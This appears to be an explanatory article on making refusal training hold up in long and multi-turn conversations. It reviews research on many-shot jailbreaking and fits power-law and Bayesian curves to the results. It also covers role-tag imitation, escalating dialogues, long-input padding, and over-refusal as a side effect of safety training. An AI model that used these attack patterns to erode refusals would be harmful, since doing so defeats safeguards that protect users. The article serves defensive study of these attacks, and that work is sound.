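# Safety fine-tuning on long and multi-turn adversarial conversations

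## What long conversations do to safety training

Refusal training is fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) that teaches a language model to decline harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Developers apply it to the models behind ChatGPT and similar assistants after those models have learned to write by predicting large amounts of text. Most of the training examples contain a single request and a single reply. But people also talk to assistants for an hour, return to a question from a different angle, or paste in a whole book, and a model that consistently refuses harmful requests in short exchanges can become less reliable under those conditions. Since about 2024, researchers have tried to fix this by including long and adversarial conversations in the training.

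The length of a conversation can be measured in turns or tokens. A turn is one user message and the assistant's reply. A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take in at once, and it has to hold the whole conversation so far. *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), a post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says the window was about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023, roughly a long essay, and that some models accepted a million or more by April 2024. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) lists 2 million for xAI's Grok 4 Fast. Conversations too long for any of the early assistants now fit easily, and models have to keep refusing harmful requests throughout them.

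### How refusal training works

Developers usually train models in stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a typical sequence of supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning.

Supervised fine-tuning means training a model to reproduce given example answers. For refusal, the examples pair harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with useful replies. Training lowers the negative log-likelihood of those answers, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives them:

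$$\text{NLL}(y \mid x) = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $y$ is the answer and $x$ is everything in the prompt. A lower negative log-likelihood means a more likely answer. An answer with probability 0.5 has a value of about 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has about 4.6. Training makes a refusal likely given the prompts in the dataset, but the formula doesn't determine whether the refusal is still likely when $x$ contains forty earlier turns followed by the same request.

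Preference training uses pairs of answers and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse, usually through direct preference optimization (DPO). In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), for example, the model answers each harmful prompt three times. If it produces both a refusal and an unsafe answer, the two form a pair, with the refusal as the preferred answer and the unsafe one as the rejected answer.

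In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own answers, scored by a reward. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) bases the reward on an automated judge, which gives each answer a grade $g$ from 1 to 5. For a harmful request, 1 is a refusal and 5 is full compliance, and the reward is $(5-g)/4$. For a harmless request, 1 is a refusal or a useless reply and 5 is a fully helpful one, and the reward is $(g-1)/4$. When the model shows its reasoning, a quarter of the reward on harmful requests depends on that reasoning. A model that refused everything would get a reward of 1 on every harmful request and 0 on every harmless one.

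The harmless half of that reward guards against over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one. *TRACE* (2026) notes that safety fine-tuning often causes over-refusal, along with some loss of general ability. To counter over-refusal, *How I Aligned Your Model* adds short harmless requests to the safety data, in the same form as the harmful ones. Without them, short requests for a task would appear in that data almost only next to refusals, and a model could learn to refuse such requests even when they are harmless.

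The whole procedure works well on single requests. Latif and colleagues tested released checkpoints of Olmo 3, a later model in the same open family, on SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time. The rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning, rose during the preference stage, and was 3.9% at the end of all stages. Safety data doesn't account for the whole drop, because these stages teach a great deal besides refusal. Still, the drop is large, and a developer who looked only at this benchmark would have good reason to think the work was finished.

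### Why single requests leave a gap

The problem is the kind of training data, not the amount. The Olmo 3 recipe has 2.1 million supervised examples and 150,000 preference pairs, according to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). But *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) points out that open recipes like this one consist mainly of single-turn data, and nobody has thought very systematically about what any longer conversations in them contribute. Most safety procedures likewise train on short, isolated harmful prompts, according to *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026).

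The resulting weakness is usually called mismatched generalization, an idea that *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) credits to Wei and colleagues. A model gets its general abilities from a huge and varied body of text, while its safety training covers much less and tends to fit the particular patterns in its examples. The model can therefore understand some inputs that its safety training doesn't cover, and a long conversation is a likely example. If nearly every harmful request in training was the opening message of a short exchange, refusal may have come to depend partly on the exchange being short and the request coming first, much as it can depend on the request being stated plainly.

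There is some direct evidence that models do not automatically learn conversational behaviour from single-turn training, though it concerns the quality of replies, not safety. Graf and colleagues compared a model's reply at the end of a conversation with its own reply to the same request asked alone. If conversation did not make the model's replies worse, the conversational reply would win half of these comparisons. For the supervised version of Olmo 3 7B, it won 30.1%. Adding only 10,000 artificial multi-turn conversations to the training data raised that to 42.9%, but lowered the model's scores on separate tests of instruction-following and knowledge.

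Some researchers doubt that closing the gap requires multi-turn data. *TRACE*, a training method, uses only single-turn preference pairs and changes the training objective, with the aim of also protecting against multi-turn attacks. The *TRACE* paper cites work by Yang and colleagues (2025) suggesting that an attacker can recover much of the advantage of a multi-turn attack by varying a single-turn one. If that is right, part of the apparent weakness to conversation is a weakness to repeated attempts, and training on dialogues may be slightly misdirected.

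### Bad examples, escalation and distance

"Long conversation" covers at least three conditions, and a model could be robust to one but not another. A harmless example of refusal makes them easier to distinguish. Suppose a developer has trained an assistant never to give away the ending of a detective novel.

In a many-shot attack, a single prompt contains many examples of an assistant behaving badly, followed by the real request. Each example, or shot, is a question-and-answer pair for the model to imitate. In the detective-novel example, the user would paste in two hundred exchanges in which an assistant names the murderer, then ask about one more book. With a handful of examples, the trained assistant still declines. Anthropic tested up to 256 examples and found that beyond a certain number, harmful answers became increasingly common, following a power law. Anthropic's explanation is in-context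 learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. If this is right, the problem may be hard to train away without weakening one of the model's most useful abilities.

An escalating dialogue moves over several turns from harmless questions to a harmful goal. For example, a user trying to get a model to reveal the ending of a mystery might ask who the suspects are, then which of them had a key to the library, then who is missing from the last chapter. No single question asks for the ending, but by the third answer the model has revealed it. To refuse, the model has to read the current message in light of the earlier ones. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the same difficulty, in which a request can look ordinary by itself but mean something else after earlier signs of distress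 or harmful intent. The model's own replies also become part of the prompt, so once it has conceded a little, the concession stays in the history and may make the next one easier. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) focuses on this build-up of history and reports that models which look robust on isolated requests can fail quickly and repeatably as it accumulates.

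The remaining condition is plain distance. The user pastes three hundred pages of railway timetables and asks for the ending of the novel somewhere around them. Nothing in the timetables encourages a bad answer. They only put a great deal of text between the request and the setting in which the model learned to decline. (If the no-endings rule stood in the operator's opening instructions, the same text would separate the model from the rule as well, which is a concern for training on the instruction hierarchy, the order of priority among instructions.)

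Adding irrelevant text to a harmful request can change how often a model refuses it, but the reason is hard to determine. Hadeliya and colleagues gave models harmful tasks to carry out with software tools and padded the prompts with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant material. With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to roughly half its starting level according to the main text. GPT-5's rate stayed high. The researchers suggest that training may concentrate on short sequences, so very long tasks fall outside it. But Grok 4 Fast also became unable to complete harmless tasks at that length, and the researchers suspect that some of the extra refusals elsewhere had causes other than safety training. A model that has lost track of the request may refuse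 or comply more or less by accident.

### What happens in practice

On 26 August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement about users in acute mental distress, that its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations than in common, short exchanges, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a crisis line when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

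OpenAI has since reported progress. Two months later, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that OpenAI's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in a new set of long conversations, chosen because they were likely to cause failures. The company's May 2026 update on recognizing context reported that safe responses in long conversations rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. These results come from OpenAI's own tests of its own models. They also concern people in crisis, who, unlike persistent attackers, are mostly not trying to defeat the safeguards.

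Attacks are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of harmful goals for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within its budget of attempts, turns or time. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) was an early warning about single-prompt testing. Its human testers, working over several turns, could exceed a 70% success rate against defences with reported single-digit rates on automated single-turn attacks, though the researchers urged caution in comparing the two set-ups.

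Safety training can fail within a few turns, even without expert testers. In *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 scenarios in which a user describes a serious illness, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication. Two follow-up messages then pursue the same aim in a different framing, such as a general educational question. These messages were fixed in advance and did not adapt to the model's replies. Across eight models, 26.4% of first replies and 63.0% of second replies were unsafe. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later turned unsafe. An automated judge labeled the replies and agreed with two physicians on 94.3% of a sample.

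Comparing models on their first replies can favor the one more likely to become unsafe later in the conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8% against 33.8%), but 96.2% of its conversations that started safely later became unsafe, against 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini. Such reversals occurred in only 4 of 28 pairs of models, so the first reply is still a useful but imperfect guide.

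Salmani and Lewis tested conversations much longer than three turns, using a second copy of each model to play a user who keeps pressing for the same harmful goal. The share of safe replies fell from 85–100% at the start to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first. The simulated user's messages became milder on average while the replies kept getting worse, which hints that accumulated history matters, although a mild-looking message can still serve a harmful aim. The study covers three open models, two harmful prompts and one automated judge, and Salmani and Lewis do not claim to have isolated length as the cause. It is still a convincing enough demonstration that the decline can continue well past the point where most tests stop.

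None of these models had refusal training designed for fifty turns of pressure, as far as the studies report. For a model that does, the early turns may reveal very little. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, uses the hazard rate from survival statistics, which is the chance that a conversation fails at a given turn if it has not failed already. Suppose one trained model has a hazard of 1% per turn and another 0.1%. After five turns, about 95% of the first model's conversations are still safe and 99.5% of the second's, a difference that a small test could easily miss. After fifty turns, the figures are about 61% and 95%. The early turns could reveal even less if the hazard is not constant, because two models could match exactly for the first five turns and differ only later. When Anthropic fine-tuned a model against many-shot prompts in 2024, the training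 "merely delayed" the harmful answers. What kind of training, then, keeps one model safe at turn fifty when another that looked equally safe at turn five is not?

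## Training against prompts filled with harmful examples

Many-shot attacks are convenient to study because a tester can set their length with a single number. The tester puts the same request after 8, 64 and 200 examples of an assistant behaving badly, and measures the model's resistance each time. Two groups have trained models against such prompts and tested them this way. Anthropic found that training only increased the number of examples needed to get harmful answers, but a 2025 study of a smaller model found that training could largely stop resistance from declining as examples were added. The experiments differed enough that both results could be right.

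### How resistance falls as examples accumulate

The full paper behind Anthropic's 2024 post gives the rate of harmful answers from Claude 2.0 in four categories of request, including deception and discrimination. With eight examples in the prompt, the rate was below 1.2% in every category, so a tester who stopped there would have concluded that the attack didn't work. With 32 examples the rate was between 4% and 18%, and with 205 it was between 39% and 73%.

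Counting harmful answers is too coarse to show what happens at the short end. If the probability of a harmful answer rises from one in a billion to one in a million, a sample of a few hundred answers will still contain none. Anthropic therefore measured the negative log-likelihood of particular harmful answers, which can show a change even when such answers are still very rare. Averaged over many requests, it followed a simple law:

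$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(\text{harmful answer} \mid n \text{ shots})\right] = C\,n^{-\alpha} + K$$

Here $n$ is the number of shots, and $C$, $\alpha$ and $K$ are constants fitted to the measurements. With one example in the prompt, the model's resistance is $C + K$, where $C$ is the part that more examples can reduce and $K$ is a floor that the curve approaches but never reaches. The exponent $\alpha$ sets how fast the reducible part shrinks. Each doubling of $n$ multiplies that part by $2^{-\alpha}$, which is about 0.71 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and about 0.93 when $\alpha$ is 0.1.

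If $K$ is zero, the law is a straight line on a plot with two logarithmic axes. The line's intercept, which is its height at one shot, depends on $C$, and its slope depends on $\alpha$. A positive $K$ makes the line bend and level off. Anthropic often describes the intercept as resistance with no examples, which is a reasonable shorthand, although the formula has no finite value at $n = 0$.

The values depend on the length of the answer. Some of Anthropic's tests use yes-or-no questions about personality, where the harmful answer is very short and the values can fall well below 1. For longer answers, Anthropic adds up the values for all the tokens, and the totals run into the hundreds. Any particular wording of a long answer is improbable, even from a model that readily complies with harmful requests. So a high value doesn't guarantee safety, and researchers have to compare the curve with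 the answers the model actually writes to find out where it starts giving harmful ones on a given test.

### Delaying failure and preventing it

Suppose they have done that, and harmful answers become common once the negative log-likelihood has fallen to a threshold $L$. The number of shots that brings the model to this point follows directly from the law:

$$C\,n^{-\alpha} + K = L \quad\Rightarrow\quad n^{-\alpha} = \frac{L-K}{C} \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \left(\frac{C}{L-K}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

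This holds when $L > K$. If $K \geq L$, the equation has no solution because the curve never falls to the threshold. Some invented numbers, with $L = 2$ throughout, illustrate the difference.

| Model | $C$ | $\alpha$ | $K$ | Shots needed to reach the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 25 |
| Higher intercept | 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 100 |
| Still higher intercept | 40 | 0.5 | 0 | 400 |
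| Flatter slope | 10 | 0.1 | 0 | about 9.8 million |
| Raised floor, below the threshold | 10 | 0.5 | 1 | 100 |
| Raised floor, above the threshold | 10 | 0.5 | 2.5 | never |

Quadrupling $C$ moves failure from 25 shots to 400. At around 130 tokens a shot, 400 shots is about 52,000 tokens, which fits easily in a modern context window. Reducing $\alpha$ to 0.1 instead moves failure to more than a billion tokens, several hundred times the largest window mentioned earlier. Only an $\alpha$ of exactly zero, or a floor above the threshold, rules out failure at every length, but a delay that long would be enough for any real system.

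A model's resistance has to start above the threshold and stay there as the prompt gets longer. If resistance starts below the threshold, the model will misbehave at every length, even if it doesn't become less resistant as the prompt grows.

Raising the intercept has some value even when the slope doesn't change. The number of shots an attacker needs grows as $C^{1/\alpha}$, so when the slope is shallow, a small increase in $C$ raises that number a lot. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, a 10% increase in $C$ multiplies it by 2.6. Anthropic accepts that this might be enough for a model with a limited context window. But the researchers found that combining a many-shot prompt with another type of attack can lower the intercept again, and the number of shots needed then falls just as steeply. They doubted that a defence would last if it didn't change the slope.

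### The connection with ordinary learning from examples

To understand why harmful examples follow such a regular curve, Anthropic looked for the same pattern in six harmless tests of knowledge and reasoning, using Claude 2.0's base model. Correct answers to trivia and logic questions also became more likely along power laws. The researchers took this as some evidence that many-shot attacks rely on in-context learning.

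The paper also derives a power law from a toy model in which a single component of the network averages information from all the examples. As the number of examples $n$ grows, the average stabilizes, and the gap between the attack's expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. The derivation offers a possible explanation for the shape of the curve, but the researchers left checking whether real models contain such a mechanism to future work.

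If the in-context learning explanation is right, models that learn better from their prompts should be more vulnerable to this attack. Anthropic compared models of several sizes in the Claude 2.0 family and found that the larger ones tended to have steeper slopes. In the invented example above, raising $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.7 cuts the number of shots from 25 to 10, and $C$ would have to almost double to bring it back to 25. A developer who improves refusal training while also building larger models could therefore end up with no better protection against the attack.

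### Anthropic's training experiments

Anthropic first tracked the curve during ordinary training on dialogues meant to make the model helpful, harmless and honest. During supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the intercept rose but the slope didn't fall. The models became less likely to misbehave on short prompts, but each further example weakened their resistance about as much as before. Reinforcement learning also tends to change how sharply a model concentrates probability on its most likely answers, which could have raised the intercept artificially. The researchers tested this by adjusting the sampling temperature and found that the effect was much too small to explain the rise.

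The researchers then trained the model on the attack itself, using a supervised dataset of prompts with one to ten examples. The example questions, the example answers and the final question could each be harmful or harmless, giving eight combinations, but the target answer was always benign. Including harmless prompts made sense because the researchers also wanted the model to keep its ability to work with long inputs. They measured the curve at intervals during training, which ran to about 1.07 billion tokens, and tested with up to 30 examples, three times the maximum in the training data.

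The intercept rose again, but the slope on harmful examples was largely unchanged, so they influenced the model about as much as before. As training continued, the slope on benign examples went to about zero, meaning that these examples no longer made benign answers more likely. The model had evidently learned to give benign answers without needing examples of them.

Anthropic also tried reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude 2.0 model that had not yet been through that stage, replacing the usual harmful requests in the training mix with many-shot prompts of up to ten examples. Some of these prompts would succeed, and a preference model, which scores answers, would then penalize the harmful replies, correcting Claude's own mistakes. The slope still didn't change. Increasing the share of many-shot prompts to as much as half of the whole prompt mix made no qualitative difference, and the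 researchers saw no significant shift in $K$ in their fine-tuning experiments.

As a side effect, the benign answers in the test set became less likely during reinforcement learning. The researchers attributed this to a growing difference between the model's style and the style of those answers. They didn't rule out that a qualitatively different kind of fine-tuning would work, but expected it would be hard to find one that didn't make the model worse in other ways.

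Changing the prompt was much more effective on one test. With 205 harmful examples in the prompt and requests involving deception, putting warnings before and after the prompt reduced the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals at the start only reduced it to 54%. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) also changes the prompt, using a single fixed safety demonstration, and notes that defences based on training need extra computation and access to the model's parameters. However, prompt changes only work if the defender controls the prompt, and people can download an open model and run it without them.

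### A change of starting odds

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, suggest what ordinary safety training may be leaving untouched. They treat a language model as if it were weighing up hypotheses about the text in front of it. In the simplest case there are two: either this is a transcript of an assistant that behaves well, or it is a transcript of one that doesn't. Every bad example is evidence for the latter. If each example multiplies the odds by a factor $r$, then after $n$ examples

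$$\text{odds}_n = \text{odds}_0 \times r^n$$

and the odds become even when $n = \ln(1/\text{odds}_0)/\ln r$.

Safety training could reduce the starting odds, or it could change what the model does once it has accepted the bad hypothesis. Suppose the starting odds are one in a thousand and each example multiplies them by 1.1. They become even after about 72 examples. If training cuts the starting odds to one in a million, they become even after about 145. This is even less encouraging than the power law, because here a thousandfold reduction in the starting odds only adds a fixed number of examples.

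Arora and colleagues fitted their law to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to see which of these changes real training makes. The tuned version started with lower odds of unsafe behaviour, but with enough examples the fitted weight on unsafe behaviour still rose to its maximum. In experiments on small models trained from scratch on artificial data, supervised fine-tuning shifted the starting odds more slowly in larger models. Preference training with DPO changed more of what the models had learned about each task, but it also made the preferred behaviour less likely in absolute terms, a known problem with the method.

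As the researchers acknowledge, these results do not prove that models reason by Bayesian inference. When they fitted four laws to seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters, most of the differences in fit were not statistically significant. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026), which studies prompts made of text, images or both, uses a related formula in which the log-odds of a successful attack rise linearly with several features of the prompt. Fitted to some prompt configurations, the formula predicted success rates on others to within about 3 percentage points on average. The power law is therefore one of several formulas that describe the data well, and the choice among them matters mainly for predictions outside the tested range.

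### A flatter curve in a smaller model

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) reported a more encouraging result. Panickssery had also worked on the Anthropic paper. The new study used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the tuned version of the model Arora and colleagues examined, and added a short round of fine-tuning on top of Meta's safety training.

The training set had about 4,000 examples. Some were many-shot prompts that showed an assistant answering 8 to 49 harmful questions or insulting the user 8 to 65 times. Each of these prompts was followed by a good final response, either a refusal to answer a harmful question or a polite reply in the insults set. The researchers computed the training loss only on this final response, so the model learned to break the pattern without learning to reproduce it. The rest were ordinary conversations and a few number-sequence puzzles,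 included to preserve the model's ability to converse and to learn from examples.

The many-shot training prompts also varied in their role tags, which mark text as coming from the user or the assistant. A company that hosts a model can strip the real tags from user input, so an attacker has to label the speakers some other way. Half of the prompts used the real tags and half used various imitations. The model was therefore trained on the same bad pattern under many labels, always followed by a recovery.

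Before this training, the model's resistance fell steadily as harmful examples accumulated, as Anthropic's law predicts. Imitation tags alone made the decline significantly less steep. Fine-tuning flattened it further and often eliminated it. Combining the two worked best, with a flatter slope and higher resistance overall. However, the fine-tuned model's resistance still declined somewhat on the harmful questions related to the training data.

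Two other language models then judged whether the answers to the longest prompts were appropriate. These prompts contained 48 examples for most sets and 28 for the third harmful set. Only the first harmful set and the insults came from sources used in training, and the researchers tested on held-out examples. The table gives the share of appropriate answers, with a range where the two judges differed.

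| Test set | Real tags, before | Real tags, after | Imitation tags, before | Imitation tags, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmful set | 54–56% | 98% | 99% | 97–98% |
| Second harmful set | 71% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Third harmful set | 78–79% | 96% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Insults | 3–4% | 97–100% | 27–46% | 98–99% |

These large improvements carried over to harmful questions from sources not used in training. The change was clearest for insults. The original model answered only 58% of these prompts appropriately after four examples and almost none after 48, while the fine-tuned model's rate hardly changed. With no examples in the prompt, the two models performed about equally well, so the improvement came on prompts containing harmful examples, which the training had targeted.

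To check for over-refusal, Ackerman and Panickssery used 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless ones that looked harmful. The fine-tuned model refused the harmful ones at least as often as before and refused significantly fewer of the harmless ones. It also did as well as the original on a puzzle it could solve only by learning a rule from up to 64 examples. That is reassuring, though the training had included number puzzles to protect this ability. A harder test would be whether the model still copies an unusual tone or persona from legitimate examples, because that is closer to what the training taught it to resist.

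The fine-tuned model did slightly less well on conversation quality. Its average score on MT-Bench, which tests multi-turn conversation, fell from 7.85 to 7.73, well within the range of chance. But when the judges compared the two models' answers side by side in long, harmless conversations, they preferred the original model. They chose its answers 52–59% of the time on one set of everyday questions, compared with 20–23% for the fine-tuned model, and 53% compared with 18–22% on a more varied set of real conversations. The fine-tuned model explained less and used fewer lists. But its refusals were better, because they addressed the particular request while the original model gave a stock phrase. The judges preferred the new refusals 67–70% of the time on one set of harmful requests.

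The researchers suspected that a larger and more varied set of ordinary conversations would remove the difference in style. This seems plausible, given how small the training set was, but they didn't test it. The two models' answers in benign conversations did not differ significantly in appropriateness when judged one at a time.

The researchers also tried computing the loss on the bad assistant's answers, hoping the model would learn to distinguish real speakers from imitations more sharply. This was "remarkably effective" at flattening the slopes, but they abandoned it because it meant training the model to produce the harmful answers it was supposed to reject. Despite good test results, they weren't convinced that this was safe. They also tried marking the speakers in the model's internal activations, but this never reliably improved on fine-tuning alone.

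### Why the two studies disagree

The amount of training doesn't explain the disagreement. The smaller study used about 4,000 examples, each of which had to fit in a context window that Ackerman and Panickssery give as 8,192 tokens. The examples therefore total at most 33 million tokens. Anthropic's supervised run was more than thirty times longer and did not change the slope.

We also can't tell from the judged answers whether training changed the slope. In the invented example, raising $C$ from 10 to 40 moves failure from 25 shots to 400 without changing the slope. A test at 48 shots would show the model failing before training and behaving almost perfectly afterwards. Scores of 98% at that length are good news for users, but they are consistent with Anthropic's law. Only the flattened curves contradict Anthropic's finding, so the argument has to be about those curves.

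The researchers attribute this to the varied role tags, saying that without such prompts in the training data, the fine-tuned model doesn't generalize beyond its training set. This makes sense because if every bad example in training has the same format, the model can learn to recover when it sees that format. If the labels keep changing, it has to respond to something closer to the pattern of behaviour itself. Anthropic's data varied in whether the questions and answers were harmful, but the paper doesn't describe a comparable variety of tags in the training prompts.

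Still, the tags probably had different effects in the two studies for reasons unrelated to training. When Anthropic changed the labels in prompts for Claude 2.0, the intercept moved, the slope hardly changed, and the attack seemed to become more effective. The same kind of change made the untrained Llama model more resistant. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that their small model couldn't make sense of unfamiliar tags. A larger model would understand them better, so some of the protection seen with imitation tags could disappear with scale. In that case, they expected fine-tuning to look even better by comparison. But larger models may also have steeper slopes, and nobody has shown that the same method works on them.

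The range of lengths is at least as important. Anthropic trained on up to 10 examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 harmful examples and tested on up to 48. Their model had practised recovering at nearly every length they tested, so it could have flattened the curve by learning what to do at those particular lengths. Anthropic tested whether the training would still work on prompts with more examples than the model had seen in training. That is a harder test, and a more useful one for a developer whose context window is much longer than any training prompt.

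This can't be the full explanation either. Anthropic also tested prompts of one to ten examples, which were within the range it had trained on. If training at the right lengths were enough to flatten the curve, it should have been flat up to ten examples and begun to fall only after that. The paper reports no such bend, although a modest one could be hard to see over so short a range. Something else in the Llama experiment probably helped, and the varied tags and the smaller model are both plausible causes. An experiment could separate the two by training a larger model, with and without varied tags, on prompts of up to about 50 examples, then testing it on prompts of several hundred.

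### How far the protection might reach

Instead of running that test, Ackerman and Panickssery extrapolate for the first harmful set. They estimate that harmful answers begin at a negative log-likelihood of around 1.0, and that the fine-tuned model would reach this value at about $2^8$ shots if the remaining slope held. That many shots would take about 32,000 tokens, four times the context window they give for the model.

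The shot count uses a base-2 log scale, so 8 means $2^8$, or 256 shots. The estimate of 32,000 tokens confirms this, since it gives 125 tokens per shot, a realistic length for a short question and answer. On a natural-log scale, 8 would mean about 2,980 shots and more than 370,000 tokens. But 125 tokens may be a little low for these examples. Only 49 of them reliably fit into 8,192 tokens, which suggests up to 167 tokens each, so 256 shots would need up to about 43,000 tokens.

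The threshold of 1.0 is less certain. The researchers found it by comparing the original model's nearly perfect answers at 48 shots with imitation tags to its 94% appropriate answers at four shots with real tags. They took the 94% as a sign that failures had begun. Yet the same model gave 92–95% appropriate answers with no examples, so the four examples had done no visible damage. The true threshold could be lower than 1.0, in which case the fine-tuned model would keep answering appropriately beyond 256 shots if the trend continued.

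Small errors in the slope matter too. Going from 48 shots to 256 multiplies the length by about 5.3. If the true slope were twice as steep, the model would reach the threshold at about 111 shots, and if it were half as steep, at about 1,370. It is difficult to be confident about any value in that range when the measurements stop at 48 shots.

The line also may not stay straight. In the odds example, a model that starts at one in a million has odds of only about one in 10,000 after 48 examples. Judges who read a hundred of its answers at that point would probably find nothing wrong, yet the odds are even by 145 examples. Using their small models and artificial data, Arora and colleagues compared how well different laws predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%. The Bayesian law had the lowest error, 0.049 against 0.062 for the power law, which is a reason to take the possibility of a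 bend seriously. A 32,000-token prompt might also weaken refusals through its length alone, which a line fitted to shorter prompts would miss.

Ackerman and Panickssery recognize that resistance might begin to fall at lengths they couldn't test. Against this, they cite Anthropic's observation that the slope didn't change on larger models as the number of examples rose into the hundreds. But those models hadn't received this training and their resistance was already falling, so the observation offers only limited reassurance about a curve that training has made flat. Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that if resistance did start to fall, training on longer attacks might be enough to fix it. This might well work, but the developer would then need training prompts as long as the context window, unless a test well beyond the trained lengths showed that longer prompts were unnecessary.

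## Safety training on long documents and long inputs

A prompt can be long without containing any examples of bad behaviour. Someone might paste in a technical manual and ask how to misuse the equipment, ask about a report that contains one hateful passage, or make a harmful request after an hour of unrelated conversation. These prompts contain no series of bad answers for the model to imitate, so the power law for many-shot attacks doesn't directly apply. Developers have to decide whether refusal training needs long inputs like these, which take far more compute to process, or whether better short examples would be enough.

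Two separate groups have studied the problem, and both named their work *LongSafety*. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) built a training set, and Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark.

### A training set of long inputs

The training set has about 17,000 examples in eight types of task, averaging 40,900 tokens each. Five types combine a risky or sensitive question with harmless text. One adds encyclopedia entries to questions from existing safety datasets, based on the questions' keywords. Three others attach web pages to legal questions, a textbook chapter to medical exam questions, or background reading to a request for a hostile political argument. In the fifth, 10 to 30 unrelated conversations come before one that raises a safety problem.

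Two more types use documents of 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, with harmful statements planted at positions spaced evenly from beginning to end. The model has to respond safely to a question about a planted statement, or pick out the harmful statements from among decent ones. The last type is a many-shot prompt with 10 to 200 bad conversations.

Every example ends with a safe answer, which can be a refusal but is a sound reply for legal and medical questions. Many answers, such as the safer of two existing replies, came from the datasets that supplied the questions. Huang and colleagues wrote the answers about planted statements by hand, and a language model wrote the political ones to a set standard. Two doctoral students then checked whether the answer was consistent with the text in 350 examples, and their judgments agreed well.

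The researchers trained on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. The average example is longer than that, so they must have shortened or omitted some. For their main comparison, they mixed equal parts safety data and LongAlign, a general dataset of long inputs with instructions.

### Removing the long text

Huang and colleagues then tested whether the long context itself contributed anything. They made a second version of the training set with the same questions and answers but no long context, and mixed it with LongAlign in the same way. This mixture still included long inputs and the safety questions, but never in the same example. For comparison, they also used two established short safety datasets, HH-RLHF and BeaverTails.

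The long-context safety test has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about long texts, which were cut to 32,000 tokens where necessary. The score is the share of questions on which the model chose the safe answer, usually from four options. SafetyBench also uses multiple choice, but with short questions. The version of SALAD-Bench used here adds attack wording to short harmful requests. The ability score for short inputs is an average over standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and the one for long inputs is an average over document tasks. Higher is better for all scores.

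| Model and safety data (all mixed with LongAlign) | Long-context safety | SALAD-Bench | SafetyBench | Short ability | Long ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 43.2 | 5.9 | 76.2 | 58.4 | 35.2 |
| + HH-RLHF | 44.7 | 12.3 | 75.6 | 58.5 | 37.1 |
| + BeaverTails | 46.4 | 2.9 | 75.9 | 58.9 | 37.9 |
| + LongSafety, long text removed | 50.4 | 13.8 | 74.6 | 63.1 | 38.4 |
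| + LongSafety, complete | 54.5 | 33.7 | 75.7 | 63.3 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 51.4 | 7.3 | 59.9 | 61.3 | 33.8 |
| + HH-RLHF | 52.3 | 10.7 | 76.7 | 61.3 | 34.7 |
| + BeaverTails | 50.8 | 7.8 | 67.9 | 64.4 | 34.9 |
| + LongSafety, long text removed | 59.1 | 14.7 | 75.7 | 62.9 | 35.1 |
| + LongSafety, complete | 63.7 | 35.7 | 75.4 | 60.8 | 39.4 |

The complete set gave the best long-context safety on both models, and Huang and colleagues conclude that short safety data and general long data can't replace it. But the short set, which has no long safety examples, produced a little over 60% of the improvement. Llama gained 11.3 points from the complete set and 7.2 from the short one, and Qwen gained 12.2 and 7.6. The difference of four or five points between the sets is not far beyond what chance could produce on 1,000 questions, although it is somewhat reassuring that both models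 show the same pattern.

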